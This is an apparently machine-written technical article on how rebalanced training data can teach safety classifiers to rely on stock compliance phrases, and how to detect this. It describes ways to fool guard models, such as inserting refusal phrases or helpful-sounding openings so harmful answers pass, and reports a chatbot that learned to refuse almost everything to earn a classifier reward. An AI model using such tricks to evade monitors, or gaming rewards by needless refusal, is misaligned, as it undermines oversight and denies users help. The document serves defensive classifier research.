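# Compliance-template shortcuts in safety classifiers trained on rebalanced data: how they arise and how to detect them

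## How response classifiers are trained and why their data is rebalanced

A response classifier, or guard model, reads a user's prompt and a chatbot's answer and labels the answer harmful or unharmful. Companies that run chatbots use these classifiers as a backup to the chatbot's own safety training, and researchers use them to score how safely other models behave. Developers train the classifiers on large collections of labelled prompt-answer pairs. They commonly rebalance this data before or during training, meaning they change how often each kind of pair appears.

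A classifier trained in this way can learn a shortcut, meaning that it relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it. One possible shortcut is the compliance template, which is stock wording typical of answers that do what the user asked, such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide". This wording is harmless in itself, but a classifier that met it mostly in harmful answers could treat it as evidence of harm and flag a recipe because of its first line. No published study appears to have isolated this failure. The closest measured case is the opposite error. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) showed that inserting a stock refusal, such as "I cannot fulfill your request", into a harmful answer can change a guard model's verdict from harmful to unharmful. Whether compliance templates mislead classifiers in a similar way depends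 largely on the training data.

### Inputs, outputs and place in a chatbot service

Many current response classifiers are language models fine-tuned for moderation. Qwen3Guard, a family of open guard models from Alibaba, is a typical example. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes the model's input as one long instruction containing the task definition, safety policy, harm categories, dialogue and required output format. The model writes out a severity level (safe, controversial or unsafe) and a harm category. For answers, it also writes whether the answer is a refusal. "Controversial" covers content that may be harmful depending on the context or on whose policy applies, and the operator chooses whether to count it as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

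WildGuard, an open guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, also classifies harm and refusal separately. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) explain why in *WildGuard* with the question "How to kill a Python process?" A correct explanation and a needless refusal to discuss violence are both unharmful, so they can't be distinguished by the harm label alone.

In a chatbot service, the classifier scores the chatbot's answer before the service delivers or withholds it. A separate check may screen the user's prompt before the chatbot answers. Waiting for a complete answer causes delay, so the Qwen Team also built a streaming version that scores each token (a word or piece of a word) as the chatbot produces it. To avoid false alarms, this version flags an answer only when it rates two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial.

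Developers can also use the classifier's verdict as a reward when they train a chatbot, and the classifier's blind spots then affect what the chatbot learns. When the Qwen Team rewarded a small chatbot only for safe verdicts, its refusal rate on a test set of mostly harmful prompts rose from 12.9% to 96.6%, because refusing was the easy way to earn the reward.

### Recall, precision and the false-positive rate

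Three measures describe a response classifier's errors. Recall is the share of harmful answers that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are harmful. The false-positive rate is the share of unharmful answers that it flags. Papers often combine precision and recall into the F1 score, their harmonic mean.

Feng and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter WildGuard model on 282 harmful and 1,406 unharmful answers labeled by humans. They reported a recall of 67.38% and an F1 score of 75.85%. These figures imply that the classifier caught 190 harmful answers, missed 92 and raised 29 false alarms, which gives a precision of about 87% and a false-positive rate of about 2.1%.

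Precision depends on how common harm is. About one answer in six was harmful in that test. If the share were one in a hundred, with the same recall and false-positive rate, the classifier would catch 67 harmful answers out of 10,000 and flag 204 harmless ones, and precision would fall to about 25%. Chatbots use compliance templates routinely, so a classifier that reacted to one, even weakly, would raise extra false alarms among the harmless answers, which are the large majority.

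### The cells of the training data

Each example falls into one of eight cells, depending on whether the prompt is harmful or benign, whether the response refuses or complies, and whether the response is labeled harmful or unharmful. Here, a response complies if it does what the prompt asked, whether or not the result is harmful.

| Prompt | Answer | Label | Example | Expected in ordinary traffic |
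|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Compliance | Unharmful | Asked how to kill a Python process, the chatbot gives the command | By far the most common |
| Benign | Refusal | Unharmful | Asked the same question, it declines to discuss violence | Uncommon |
| Benign | Compliance | Harmful | Asked how long cooked rice keeps, it recommends a week on the counter | Rare |
| Benign | Refusal | Harmful | Asked to name a girls' football team, it declines and adds that girls cannot play | Very rare |
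| Harmful | Refusal | Unharmful | Asked for a message to cheat a grandmother out of her savings, it declines | The usual result of a harmful prompt |
| Harmful | Compliance | Harmful | Asked for the same message, it writes one | Rare |
| Harmful | Compliance | Unharmful | Asked how to forge a concert ticket, it offers a guide to drawing one in crayon | Rare |
| Harmful | Refusal | Harmful | Asked for a joke about the next town, it declines but calls the people there thieves | Very rare |

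The last column is a judgement, since no published count seems to divide live traffic this way. Research corpora partly support it. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) found that seven open models gave safe answers to at least 93% of prompts labelled malicious.

Training sets differ considerably from traffic, and some combinations of labels have no examples. In WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train WildGuard, Feng and colleagues counted 10,651 refusals among 21,286 answers to harmful prompts, and all of the refusals were labeled unharmful. A classifier trained on this data therefore gets no examples of answers that refuse a harmful prompt but are still harmful.

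For compliance templates, the important cells are those that hold compliant answers, and "Sure, here is" can open an answer in any of them. The phrase becomes a useful clue to harm only if compliant answers make up a larger share of the harmful answers than of the unharmful ones, or if harmful compliant answers use the phrase more often than harmless ones do. How far real training sets meet either condition depends on where developers get their examples.

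### Where the training answers come from

Safety-trained chatbots refuse most harmful prompts, so developers who send them such prompts get very few harmful answers. The Qwen Team therefore generated unsafe answers with base models such as Qwen2.5-72B-Base, which have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained to follow instructions or to refuse. The team's full training set has over 1.19 million examples, of which 58.8% are answers and the rest are prompts.

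Rao and colleagues instead sent each prompt to eight models with an added instruction either to refuse or to comply. Three of the models were from the Dolphin family, which is known for rarely refusing. GPT-4 then labelled the responses, and the team re-sorted those that did not match the intended label. They kept 17,821 prompts, each with one refusal and one compliance, for a total of 35,642 prompt-response pairs.

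Each prompt comes with both a refusal and a compliant answer, so the prompt alone cannot be used to predict whether the answer is a refusal. Of the 17,821 prompts, 7,270 (41%) were benign, which adds harmless compliances to the data. These should weaken any link between compliant wording and harm, though the benign share is still well below what one would expect in ordinary traffic.

When human annotators checked 500 items, they agreed with 95% of GPT-4's refusal labels but only 82% of its labels for harmful answers. Refusal is easier to recognise than harm for GPT-4, and probably for a classifier in training too. Where the harm labels are noisy, a feature tied to refusal or compliance may appear to predict the label more reliably than the content does.

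According to Feng and colleagues, developers often take unharmful answers from safety-trained models and harmful answers from models without such training. The two labels then differ in which models wrote the answers as well as in content. The unharmful answers are written in the style of a polite, cautious assistant, and the harmful ones in the style of a base model or a model instructed to comply. Models instructed to comply seem especially likely to open with a compliance template, but this is an inference, because the published audits count refusals by label and not compliance templates.

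### Four ways to rebalance

Raw collections rarely have the proportions a developer wants. If 3.6% of answers are harmful, a classifier that labels every answer unharmful is right 96.4% of the time but catches none of the harmful ones. Training on such data without any correction pushes a classifier partly towards labelling everything unharmful, because the harmless majority dominates the loss, the error score that training is meant to reduce. Developers have four main remedies.

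The first is to drop examples from groups that are too large. This shortens training and stops the largest group from dominating, but it reduces variety. In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale for Ant Group's guard model of the same name, cutting 1,121,574 examples that had passed quality checks to 811,897. They aimed for a ratio of about 5.5 : 4 : 0.5 between safe, unsafe and borderline examples, and ended with 450,000 safe, 317,134 unsafe and 44,763 borderline. They wanted enough unsafe examples for the classifier to learn from, enough safe ones to keep it from blocking harmless text, and some borderline ones to teach it about ambiguity. They also sampled across nine types of risk so that frequent types would not crowd out rare ones. The ratio covers 450,437 prompts and 361,460 answers together. Liu and colleagues give no separate ratio for answers, so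 the balance of the data used to train the classifier on responses is unclear.

Repeating examples from a small group keeps all the data, so it suits datasets with so few harmful answers that balancing them by dropping safe ones would discard too much. Developers also repeat difficult examples. Liu and colleagues repeated those that their model got wrong in all three attempts. The drawback is that each copy has the same wording, so any stock phrases are repeated too. Mishra and colleagues, who had 3.6% harmful pairs, tried both repeating and dropping examples to raise the share to 20%. This would take about seven copies of each harmful pair, or the removal of about 85% of the safe ones.

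Loss weighting makes errors on rare examples count for more without changing the dataset. Giving an example a weight of five has the same effect on the total loss as including it five times. The weight is easier to tune, and developers often limit it. Da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, trained small prompt classifiers with a separate weight for each harm category. Each weight was the square root of the ratio of examples outside the category to examples inside it, capped at 12. A category with one example for every hundred others therefore got a weight of 10 instead of 100.

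They then removed the weighting from one small network. The share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 48.7% to 26.0%, and the share of harmless prompts it wrongly flagged fell from 16.7% to 9.0%. Weighting had therefore made the network more likely to flag both harmful and harmless prompts. The experiment used a single random seed and a prompt classifier, so the exact figures are weak evidence about response classifiers, but the direction of the effect is still informative.

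Adding synthetic examples is the only one of the four methods that can fill an empty cell, because such a cell has no examples to repeat or reweight. Rao and colleagues trained a classifier on an early version of their data and found that most of the troublesome categories were compliant answers with caveats or warnings. They had GPT-4 write more answers of the kinds the classifier had mislabelled, and added 1,167 refusals and 1,167 compliances. Aegis2, another safety dataset, includes 5,200 added synthetic safe answers, which Feng and colleagues describe as a mix of refusals, offers of other help, explanations of possible harm and attempts to redirect the conversation. Such additions can weaken the correlation between a label and one style of writing, but they can also create a new one, because a single model writes them all and its writing has its own patterns.

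### How the share of safe examples sets the classifier's strictness

Most rebalancing aims to improve the classifier overall, but the ratio of safe to unsafe examples also affects where the classifier draws the boundary between the two labels. In preliminary experiments, the Qwen Team compared a training set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples against one with twice the proportion of safe examples. The model trained on the second set was more permissive, labeling some borderline cases safe that the first model labeled unsafe. The team gives no figures for the size of the shift.

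A short calculation shows why one would expect this. Suppose an idealised classifier, whose probabilities match its training data, is trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples and gives an answer a 60% probability of being unsafe, which is odds of 3 to 2. Doubling the safe examples without changing their content halves the odds to 3 to 4, so the probability drops to 43% and the verdict changes to safe. An answer at 90% drops only to 82% and stays unsafe. The verdict changes only for answers that were between 50% and 67%, which fits the observation that borderline cases were the ones that changed.

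The Qwen Team used this effect to find controversial examples. They split the training data into two halves and trained two models on the first half, adjusting the proportions of the data to make one model strict and the other loose. Both models then labelled the second half, and the team marked an example as controversial when the two models' predictions differed. They then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure, so that no model labelled the data it was trained on. On answers from the SafeRLHF benchmark, the 4-billion-parameter model scored an F1 of 67.9 without the controversial label, compared with 70.0 in strict mode and 63.2 in loose mode with it.

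The report's description of its strict and loose models contradicts the finding that led to them, which is that more safe examples make a model more permissive. The same section says that the strict model was trained with a larger proportion of *safe* examples and tends to predict unsafe, while the loose model was trained with a larger proportion of *unsafe* examples and tends to predict safe. Nothing in the description of the procedure would reverse the effect.

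The two recipes were most likely swapped in the write-up. The permissive effect agrees with the calculation above and with the weighting experiment by da Cruz Filho and colleagues, whose network flagged more when harmful examples were given more weight. A developer who wants a strict model should therefore increase the unsafe share and confirm on held-out data that the model has become stricter.

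## What counts as a compliance-template shortcut

Changing the share of safe examples makes a classifier stricter or looser on borderline answers of every kind. A shortcut is more selective, because it shifts the verdict according to one particular feature. To count as a compliance-template shortcut, a fault must meet three conditions:

- Association: in the training data, the template appears more often under one label than under the other.
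- Irrelevance: the template does not determine harm, so adding or removing it leaves the correct label as it was.
- Reliance: adding or removing the template, and changing nothing else, changes the classifier's verdict.

The term "shortcut" goes back to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which applied it to decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but guessed at random once the objects moved, because it had learned locations instead of shapes. Testing it on more pictures with the old layout could not have revealed this, since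 classifying by location and classifying by shape give the same answers on them.

If a test set comes from the same sources as the training data, a classifier that relies on the phrase "Sure, here is" can score as well as one that uses the content. The reliance condition is therefore based on how the classifier's output changes when the phrase is changed, rather than on its accuracy.

### Why the definition needs all three conditions

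Without the association condition, the definition would include ordinary fragility, because almost any inserted sentence can change a few borderline verdicts. When Feng and colleagues put "The capital of France is Paris" at the start of harmful answers, between 0.7% and 5% of the verdicts changed from harmful to unharmful, depending on the guard model. Training is unlikely to have taught the models to associate this sentence with safe answers, so rebalancing the data would probably not help. The condition does limit what outsiders can prove. The developers of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard have not published how refusals and compliances divide between the labels in their training data, so an outsider can show that a phrase changes these models' verdicts, but not that the data taught them to react to it.

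The irrelevance condition keeps correct judgements from being counted as shortcuts. A sentence such as "Tell her you will post the photos unless she pays" appears mostly in harmful answers, and deleting it may well change the verdict to unharmful. Both verdicts are correct, because that sentence made the answer harmful.

The definition requires that the classifier rely on the template, because otherwise it would describe a dataset instead of a classifier. Large datasets are full of accidental correlations, such as photographs in which cows nearly always stand on grass. Geirhos and colleagues call these shortcut opportunities. A classifier that still recognises a cow on a beach does not rely on the grass and needs no repair. The same is true of a guard model whose training data contained the template mostly in harmful answers, but which classifies a recipe by its instructions.

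Classifiers can also rely on the template to different degrees. Suppose the template adds 0.2 to a classifier's harm score and the classifier flags anything above 0.5. A recipe that goes from 0.1 to 0.3 is still not flagged, but a first-aid answer that goes from 0.4 to 0.6 is. An unchanged verdict on one answer is therefore weak evidence that the classifier ignores the template. A better measure is how many verdicts change when the template is added to many answers, compared with how many change when a neutral sentence is added in the same place.

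### The objection that compliance is evidence of harm

Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution to a task is "in the eye of the beholder". Few people would dispute that shape is the right way to tell stars from moons, but the right basis for judging a chatbot's answer is more debatable. If a user asks how to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi and the chatbot complies, the answer is harmful. Compliance is then a good reason to flag the answer, and a phrase that announces compliance looks like one too.

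The training data give this some support. Feng and colleagues counted 10,635 compliant answers to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, of which 8,341 (78%) are labeled harmful, compared with none of the refusals. In GR-Train, the dataset behind the GuardReasoner family of guard models, 88% of such answers are labeled harmful.

Mishra and colleagues go further and label an answer harmful if it complies with a malicious intent. They argue that an answer's first words, such as "Sure! Here is how", already show whether it will comply. With only the first 30% of an answer, their fine-tuned classifiers reached about 85–95% of their full-answer score on a measure that combines precision and recall. For four of the five classifiers, most of the gain from including the answer came from its first 10%.

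The objection runs together the act of complying and the wording that announces it. Compliance is a property of the whole answer, and either can occur without the other. Numbered instructions for getting into the Wi-Fi comply without announcing anything, while "Sure, here is how" may introduce the suggestion to ask the neighbour for the password. Once a classifier has the prompt and the rest of the answer, the announcement adds no information about harm:

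P(harmful | prompt, content, template) = P(harmful | prompt, content)

The template helps only a classifier that has not fully used the answer's content, so a phrase can help during training and still be the wrong thing to rely on when the whole answer is available.

How informative the announcement is also depends on the prompt. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) point out in *HaloGuard 2.0*, a report on a streaming response classifier, that whether "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmful depends entirely on the question. Compliance is the desired response to a benign prompt. Even among compliant answers to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, 22% are unharmful, and a rule that equated compliance with harm would misclassify them. The results from Mishra and colleagues do not show that the template itself carries the early signal, because the first tenth of an answer can also contain the first instruction.

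It is harder to say what counts as a shortcut in streaming classifiers, which must often judge an answer before its content exists. If the prompt is harmful, an opening that promises help is then a fair reason for suspicion. HaloGuard 2.0 flags an answer as soon as one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70, and Lenin and colleagues give "Sure. Step 1: ..." as the kind of opening that the single-token rule should catch. A harmless continuation can't reverse the verdict. It seems reasonable to suspect an answer because of its opening if later text can clear it, but a final verdict based on an opening phrase is hard to distinguish from the shortcut.

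A stock word sometimes carries the content of an answer. "Sure" is dangerous advice in reply to "Can a three-month-old eat honey?", because honey can give infants botulism. The word fails the irrelevance condition, so it does not count as a template in that answer. Similarly, if a chatbot replies "Of course, he deserves it" to a plan for revenge, some policies would treat the endorsement as harmful even if no help followed. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that other definitions of harm would give other labels. A tester therefore has to choose a definition before deciding whether a phrase is irrelevant.

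### Read as harmful or read as safe

A classifier can mistake the template for a sign of harm or of safety, depending on which label it accompanied in training. If the harmful answers came largely from models instructed to comply, the classifier will probably raise the false alarms on ordinary help described earlier. It might also miss harmful answers that lack the template, because it would treat the absence as a sign of safety.

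The opposite can happen if the unharmful answers came from cheerful assistants responding to benign prompts, and the harmful ones from base models that continued the text. The classifier may then treat the template as a sign of safety and let harmful instructions through when they sound helpful. An attacker who knew this could tell the chatbot to begin every answer with the phrase. This shortcut mainly weakens protection, whereas treating the template as a sign of harm mainly makes the system less useful.

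Both accounts are inferences from how developers collect data. The closest measurement is a control in the refusal-phrase study by Feng and colleagues, who added "Here is the information you requested" to the start of harmful answers. The phrase never changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to unharmful. The other eight guard models made that change for at most 5.1% of the answers, and the one with the highest rate did so almost as often with the sentence about Paris. These results give little sign that the models associate the phrase with safe answers. They don't show whether the models ignore the phrase or associate it with harm, because neither would change a verdict from harmful to unharmful. Distinguishing the two would require adding the phrase to unharmful answers, and Feng and colleagues report no such test.

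### Hard cases

The table applies the definition to a classifier suspected of reading the template as harmful.

| Answer | Correct label | Change to make | Sign of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chicken recipe opens with "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" | Unharmful | Delete the opening | The verdict goes from harmful to unharmful |
| Instructions for a phishing scam begin at step one, with no opening line | Harmful | Add the template | The verdict goes from unharmful to harmful |
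| "Sure, here is how to pick the lock" introduces only a remark that locks take patience | Usually unharmful | Delete the announcement | The verdict goes from harmful to unharmful |
| The chatbot declines to write malware, then supplies it after "but here is how it is done" | Harmful | Delete "but here is how it is done" | The verdict goes from harmful to unharmful |
| Asked how to forge a concert ticket, the chatbot offers "a guide" to drawing one in crayon | Unharmful | Delete the template and keep the prompt | The verdict goes from harmful to unharmful |

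If the classifier still flags the recipe after the template is deleted, something other than the template is the cause. For example, Lenin and colleagues found that their classifier flagged harmless answers for words such as "shoot" in the context of photography. Adding the template to the phishing scam corrects the verdict, but there is still a fault, because the classifier should have labeled the scam correctly from the instructions alone.

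Whether flagging the empty announcement about the lock counts as a shortcut depends on the policy. The grading rubric in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) has a separate category, "deflected", for answers that engage with a harmful request but give nothing actionable. If the policy counts only usable content as harmful, flagging such an answer for its opening line is a clear case of the shortcut. If the policy also forbids agreeing to help, the announcement itself violates it, so the irrelevance condition fails. People who test jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training) face the same difficulty when deciding whether an attack has worked.

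Lenin and colleagues judge an answer that refuses and then complies by its content, so it is unsafe from the point where the procedure begins, whatever came before. An attacker could evade one of their earlier models by putting a single refusal sentence in front of a harmful answer. The refusal phrase causes that miss, so it is the same kind of error that Feng and colleagues studied. The malware answer contains both a refusal and a statement that it will help. These may push the verdict in opposite directions, so a tester should delete them one at a time.

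A false alarm on the crayon guide could come from the template, the prompt or the two together. We can test the template's effect by deleting it, and the prompt's effect by keeping the answer but changing the request from a forged ticket to a children's craft project.

### Faults that look similar

Keyword bias on prompts is the closest relative with published measurements outside the refusal-phrase work. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, ranked words in the training prompts of two guard models by local mutual information, which measures how strongly a word w goes with a label y:

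LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log[p(y | w) / p(y)]

The logarithm is positive when the word makes the label more likely than it is overall, and the factor p(w, y) gives more weight to common words. In WildGuard's training prompts, the five strongest signs that a prompt was safe were "?", "I", "What", "How" and "can", because harmless prompts tended to be questions and harmful ones tended to be commands.

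The team then built meaningless prompts from 1 to 100 harm-associated words. WildGuard and Nvidia's NemoGuard generally rejected these prompts more often as the number of words grew, and more often than prompts made from random words. In the reverse test, the team appended up to 100 safe-associated words to 683 harmful prompts. NemoGuard wrongly accepted as many as 135 of them and WildGuard as many as 20. The models' recall on the same benchmark implies that they already accepted about 40 and 5 of the unaltered prompts, respectively, so the added words raised the totals by roughly 95 and 15.

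Keywords do not fully explain WildGuard's classifications. On XSTest, a benchmark of safe and harmful prompts that sound dangerous, safe-associated words made up a larger share of the harmful prompts (36.2%) than of the safe ones, yet WildGuard caught 91.5% of the harmful prompts.

Tasawong and colleagues also tried to cancel the effect of keywords. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which keeps the keywords but removes most of the meaning, and subtracted a weighted share of the shuffled prompt's score from the original score. When they applied this correction at full strength to harm-associated words, WildGuard's average precision rose from 69.2% to 75.0%, but its recall fell from 93.6% to 86.3% because the keywords had also contributed to correct verdicts.

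These experiments tested only prompts, so they show that guard models pick up surface wording but don't show whether they pick up compliance templates. It is also less certain that large numbers of added keywords meet the irrelevance condition. Feng and colleagues object that they may change a prompt's meaning or supply real evidence of harm, which a single stock sentence is less likely to do.

A classifier may also base its decision on the prompt alone. Lenin and colleagues tested for this with 332 pairs, each made up of a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt. Their initial model flagged only the unsafe answer in 13.9% of pairs, both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe one. They conclude that it was mostly judging the prompt, which the two answers shared.

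Lenin and colleagues also report that, in an intermediate model, the harm score at the first token of the answer averaged 0.59 for safe answers the model would wrongly flag and 0.24 for safe ones it would not. They say this gap can only come from the prompt, but their score also takes in the token at that position, so an opening "Sure" could have contributed.

Length and list format are easy to confuse with the template, because a guide is usually longer than a refusal and often has numbered steps. A tester can vary each feature separately, since adding "Sure, here is" barely changes the length and rewriting the steps as a paragraph leaves the phrase in place. Lenin and colleagues gave the safe and unsafe answers in their later training pairs similar lengths, which makes length a poor clue to the label.

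A classifier may instead recognise which model wrote the answer. In an early round of corrective training, Lenin and colleagues took the safe and unsafe answers in each pair from different models. The share of pairs that the classifier judged correctly rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its average F1 score on six benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. They attribute part of this gap to the classifier learning the two models' writing styles, and they later took both answers in each pair from the same model.

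A stock opening can be part of a wider writing style, so a classifier may rely on both. Researchers can test for the template alone by deleting the opening, and for the wider style by having another model paraphrase the rest of the answer without changing its meaning.

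## How resampling changes what a stock phrase predicts

Rebalancing can strengthen the link between a phrase and harm, reverse it or leave it unchanged, depending on which examples the developer repeats, drops or replaces. An example with invented figures can illustrate the calculation, but it can't show how often real training sets have the problem.

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers. 8,000 are harmless answers to benign requests (benign compliances), and 60% of them open with a compliance template. Another 1,800 are refusals, which never use the template. The remaining 200 are harmful compliances, and 80% of them open with it. The template appears in 4,800 benign compliances and 160 harmful ones, so 3.2% of answers with the template are harmful, compared with 2% of all answers.

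The likelihood ratio measures how much more often the template appears in harmful answers than in unharmful ones:

P(template | harmful) / P(template | unharmful) = 0.80 / 0.49 = 1.63

The lower figure is 49% instead of 60% because the unharmful answers include the refusals. The ratio of 1.63 makes the template a weak sign of harm. At a ratio of 1, the template would carry no information about harm, and below 1 it would be a sign of safety. The table shows how this ratio changes in three training sets that a developer might build.

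| Dataset | Harmful answers (with template) | Unharmful answers (with template) | Likelihood ratio | Harmful share of templated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original traffic | 200 (160) | 9,800 (4,800) | 1.63 | 3.2% |
| Case A: harmful answers repeated | 9,800 (7,840) | 9,800 (4,800) | 1.63 | 62% |
| Case B: most benign compliances dropped | 1,800 (1,440) | 2,000 (120) | 13.3 | 92% |
| Case C: harmful answers from a base model | 1,800 (180) | 3,600 (1,080) | 0.33 | 14% |

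### Case A: repeating harmful answers until the labels are equal

In Case A, the developer includes each harmful answer 49 times, which gives 9,800 answers under each label. Of the answers that contain the template, 62% are now harmful. The likelihood ratio is still 1.63, because copying every harmful answer equally often leaves the template in 80% of them.

Bayes' rule shows why this holds for any feature. For an answer or feature x, the odds of harm are

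P(harmful | x) / P(unharmful | x) = [P(x | harmful) / P(x | unharmful)] × [P(harmful) / P(unharmful)]

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, and the second is the prior odds, the odds of harm before seeing the answer. Suppose the developer resamples answers based only on their labels, including each harmful answer a times and each unharmful one b times. The mix of answers within each label stays the same, so the likelihood ratio does too. Only the prior odds change, by a factor of a/b. In Case A that factor is 49, which raises the prior odds from 1:49 to 1:1. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this prior probability shift and gives resampling by label as an example.

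The factor is the same for every answer, so a classifier whose probabilities match its training data ranks the answers in the same order as before. The developer can undo the shift by dividing the odds by 49, which turns 62% back into 3.2%. Raising the threshold for flagging from 50% to 98% (odds of 49 to 1) has the same effect. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) describes a correction like this for decision trees. Without the correction, a tree classifies the over-sampled class more accurately, but its overall accuracy almost always falls.

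The correction is exact in principle, but a network trained on 49 copies of each of the same 200 answers may memorise them, and then its probabilities no longer follow the formula. Dropping unharmful answers until 200 remain avoids the copies but adds sampling noise. About 98 of the 200 would have the template on average, but a random draw could easily leave anywhere from 84 to 112, which would give a likelihood ratio between 1.4 and 1.9. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) proves more generally that random dropping preserves the likelihood ratio on average and that the noise grows as fewer examples remain.

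Unlike copies, synthetic examples can change the mix within a label. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) compared several methods on five datasets using ensembles of decision trees. Correcting for prior shift repaired the probabilities after random dropping but not after SMOTE, which creates new minority examples by interpolating between existing ones. Using a language model to write extra harmful answers could cause the same problem. If the developer in Case A replaced the copies with 9,600 newly written harmful answers, 95% of them with the template, the likelihood ratio would rise from 1.63 to 1.93, and no choice of threshold would bring it back down.

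Sampling by something other than the label can also change the ratio. If the template is more common among harmful answers in some risk categories than in others, balancing by category, as Liu and colleagues did, could change how common it is among harmful answers overall. Whether this happened in their data is unknown.

### Case B: balancing refusals against harmful compliances

A developer might instead treat the task as telling refusals from harmful compliances, since harmful prompts usually produce one or the other. In Case B, the developer includes each harmful compliance nine times and keeps all 1,800 refusals but only 200 of the 8,000 benign compliances. The labels are then nearly balanced, with 1,800 harmful and 2,000 unharmful, so checking the label counts would not reveal a problem.

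After resampling, the template still appears in 80% of harmful answers, but it appears in only 6% of harmless ones, down from 49%, because the developer discarded most of the harmless answers that used it. The likelihood ratio rises to 0.80/0.06, or 13.3, and 92% of the answers that use the template are now harmful.

The rule "template means harmful" now classifies 3,320 of the 3,800 training examples correctly, or 87%. It would score about the same on a test set with the same mix. On the original traffic, it flags 4,960 of the 10,000 answers, but only 160 of the flagged answers are harmful, a precision of 3.2%. It still catches 80% of the harmful answers, so a developer who looked only at recall might not notice the problem.

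Correcting for the label shares worked in Case A but does not work in Case B. Rescaling the prior odds from Case B's 1,800:2,000 to the original 1:49 gives a templated answer a 21% probability of being harmful, but the true probability is 3.2%. For an answer without the template, it gives 0.4% instead of 0.8%. The correction works only if the developer sampled all unharmful answers at the same rate, but in Case B the developer kept every refusal and only one in 40 benign compliances.

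Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, solve this problem by correcting for the share of each group, where a group combines the label with another feature:

P_traffic(group | x) ∝ P_training(group | x) × P_traffic(group) / P_training(group)

In Case B, the groups are harmful compliances, benign compliances and refusals. The correction divides the number of harmful templated answers, 1,440, by nine and multiplies the number of benign ones, 120, by 40. This restores the original counts of 160 and 4,800, so the share of templated answers that are harmful returns to the correct 3.2%.

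To use this method, a developer needs a classifier that gives a reliable probability for each group, but many guard models output only a verdict on harm. The developer also needs each group's share of the traffic, which Sun and colleagues estimate from unlabelled examples. They warn that a network trained on data with a shortcut may never learn the features the correction needs, so they first train it with an adjustment that removes the link between group and label. In their tests on coloured digits and chest X-rays, an uncorrected classifier got worse as the correlation moved away from its training value, while the corrected ones outperformed classifiers built to ignore the correlation.

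Nearly all of the template's new predictive power comes from the refusals. Among compliant answers, 80% of the harmful ones and 60% of the benign ones have the template, a ratio of only 1.33, in both Case B and the original traffic. A classifier that already recognises refusals by their content would therefore gain little from the template, but one that has not yet learned to do so could use the template as an easy substitute.

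### Case C: taking harmful answers from a different model

The first two training sets reuse answers from the original traffic, but developers often have to take harmful answers from other models. In Case C, the developer takes 1,800 harmful texts from a base model, and only 10% of them have the template. The unharmful answers are 1,800 refusals and 1,800 benign compliances from the chatbot, and 60% of the compliances have the template.

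The likelihood ratio is now 0.10/0.30, or 0.33. A third of this training set is harmful, but only 14% of the answers with the template are, so the template now predicts safety. A classifier trained on Case C would tend to lower its harm score for answers with the template, which include 80% of the harmful answers in the original traffic.

The group correction from Sun and colleagues fails here too. It assumes that each group's answers look the same in training and in traffic, but the developer has replaced one group with text from another source. Restoring the original group sizes would leave the template in 20 harmful answers and 4,800 benign ones, so the estimated probability that an answer with the template is harmful would be 0.4%, about an eighth of the true figure.

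It is uncertain whether real data resembles Case C, but Lenin and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that it does. In the first training set for their streaming classifier, 141,599 of 144,721 unsafe answers (98%) are marked as harmful from the first token. They explain that models willing to comply tend to start answering immediately. If so, templates would be rare among these harmful answers, as in Case C. However, openings such as "Sure, here is" may have been labelled as part of the harmful text.

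The Qwen Team also used several models to write the answers, so that the classifier would not learn one model's style. This helps less if the models that write harmful answers all share a habit the others lack. The team took a more direct precaution for prompts, pairing "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that the shared wording would not predict the label. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes no similar pairing for answers.

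A feature can also become a sign of safety when a developer adds only harmless examples of it. In an early experiment, Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding unsafe answers to match. The false-positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 points, which they attribute to the classifier treating whole topics as safe. Templates could cause a similar problem if a developer tried to repair Case B by adding harmless answers that all had the template. Just over 200 such answers would be enough to make the template more common among benign compliances than among harmful ones.

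### Why weighting cannot fill an empty cell

If the developer in Case B had dropped all the benign compliances, the template would appear only in harmful answers. Reweighting could not help, because there would be no benign answers with the template left to upweight.

Statisticians call the missing requirement overlap, which means that every kind of example that occurs in the target population can also occur in the data. *Outcome Assumptions and Duality Theory for Balancing Weights* (2022) defines it for importance weighting, which weights each example by the ratio of its frequency in the target population to its frequency in the data.

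A nearly empty cell technically meets this requirement, but its examples need very large weights. In Case B, benign compliances make up 5% of the training set and 80% of the traffic, so each needs a weight of about 15. If the developer had kept two instead of 200, each would need a weight of about 1,440. How the classifier treats benign compliances would then depend on how those two happened to be worded.

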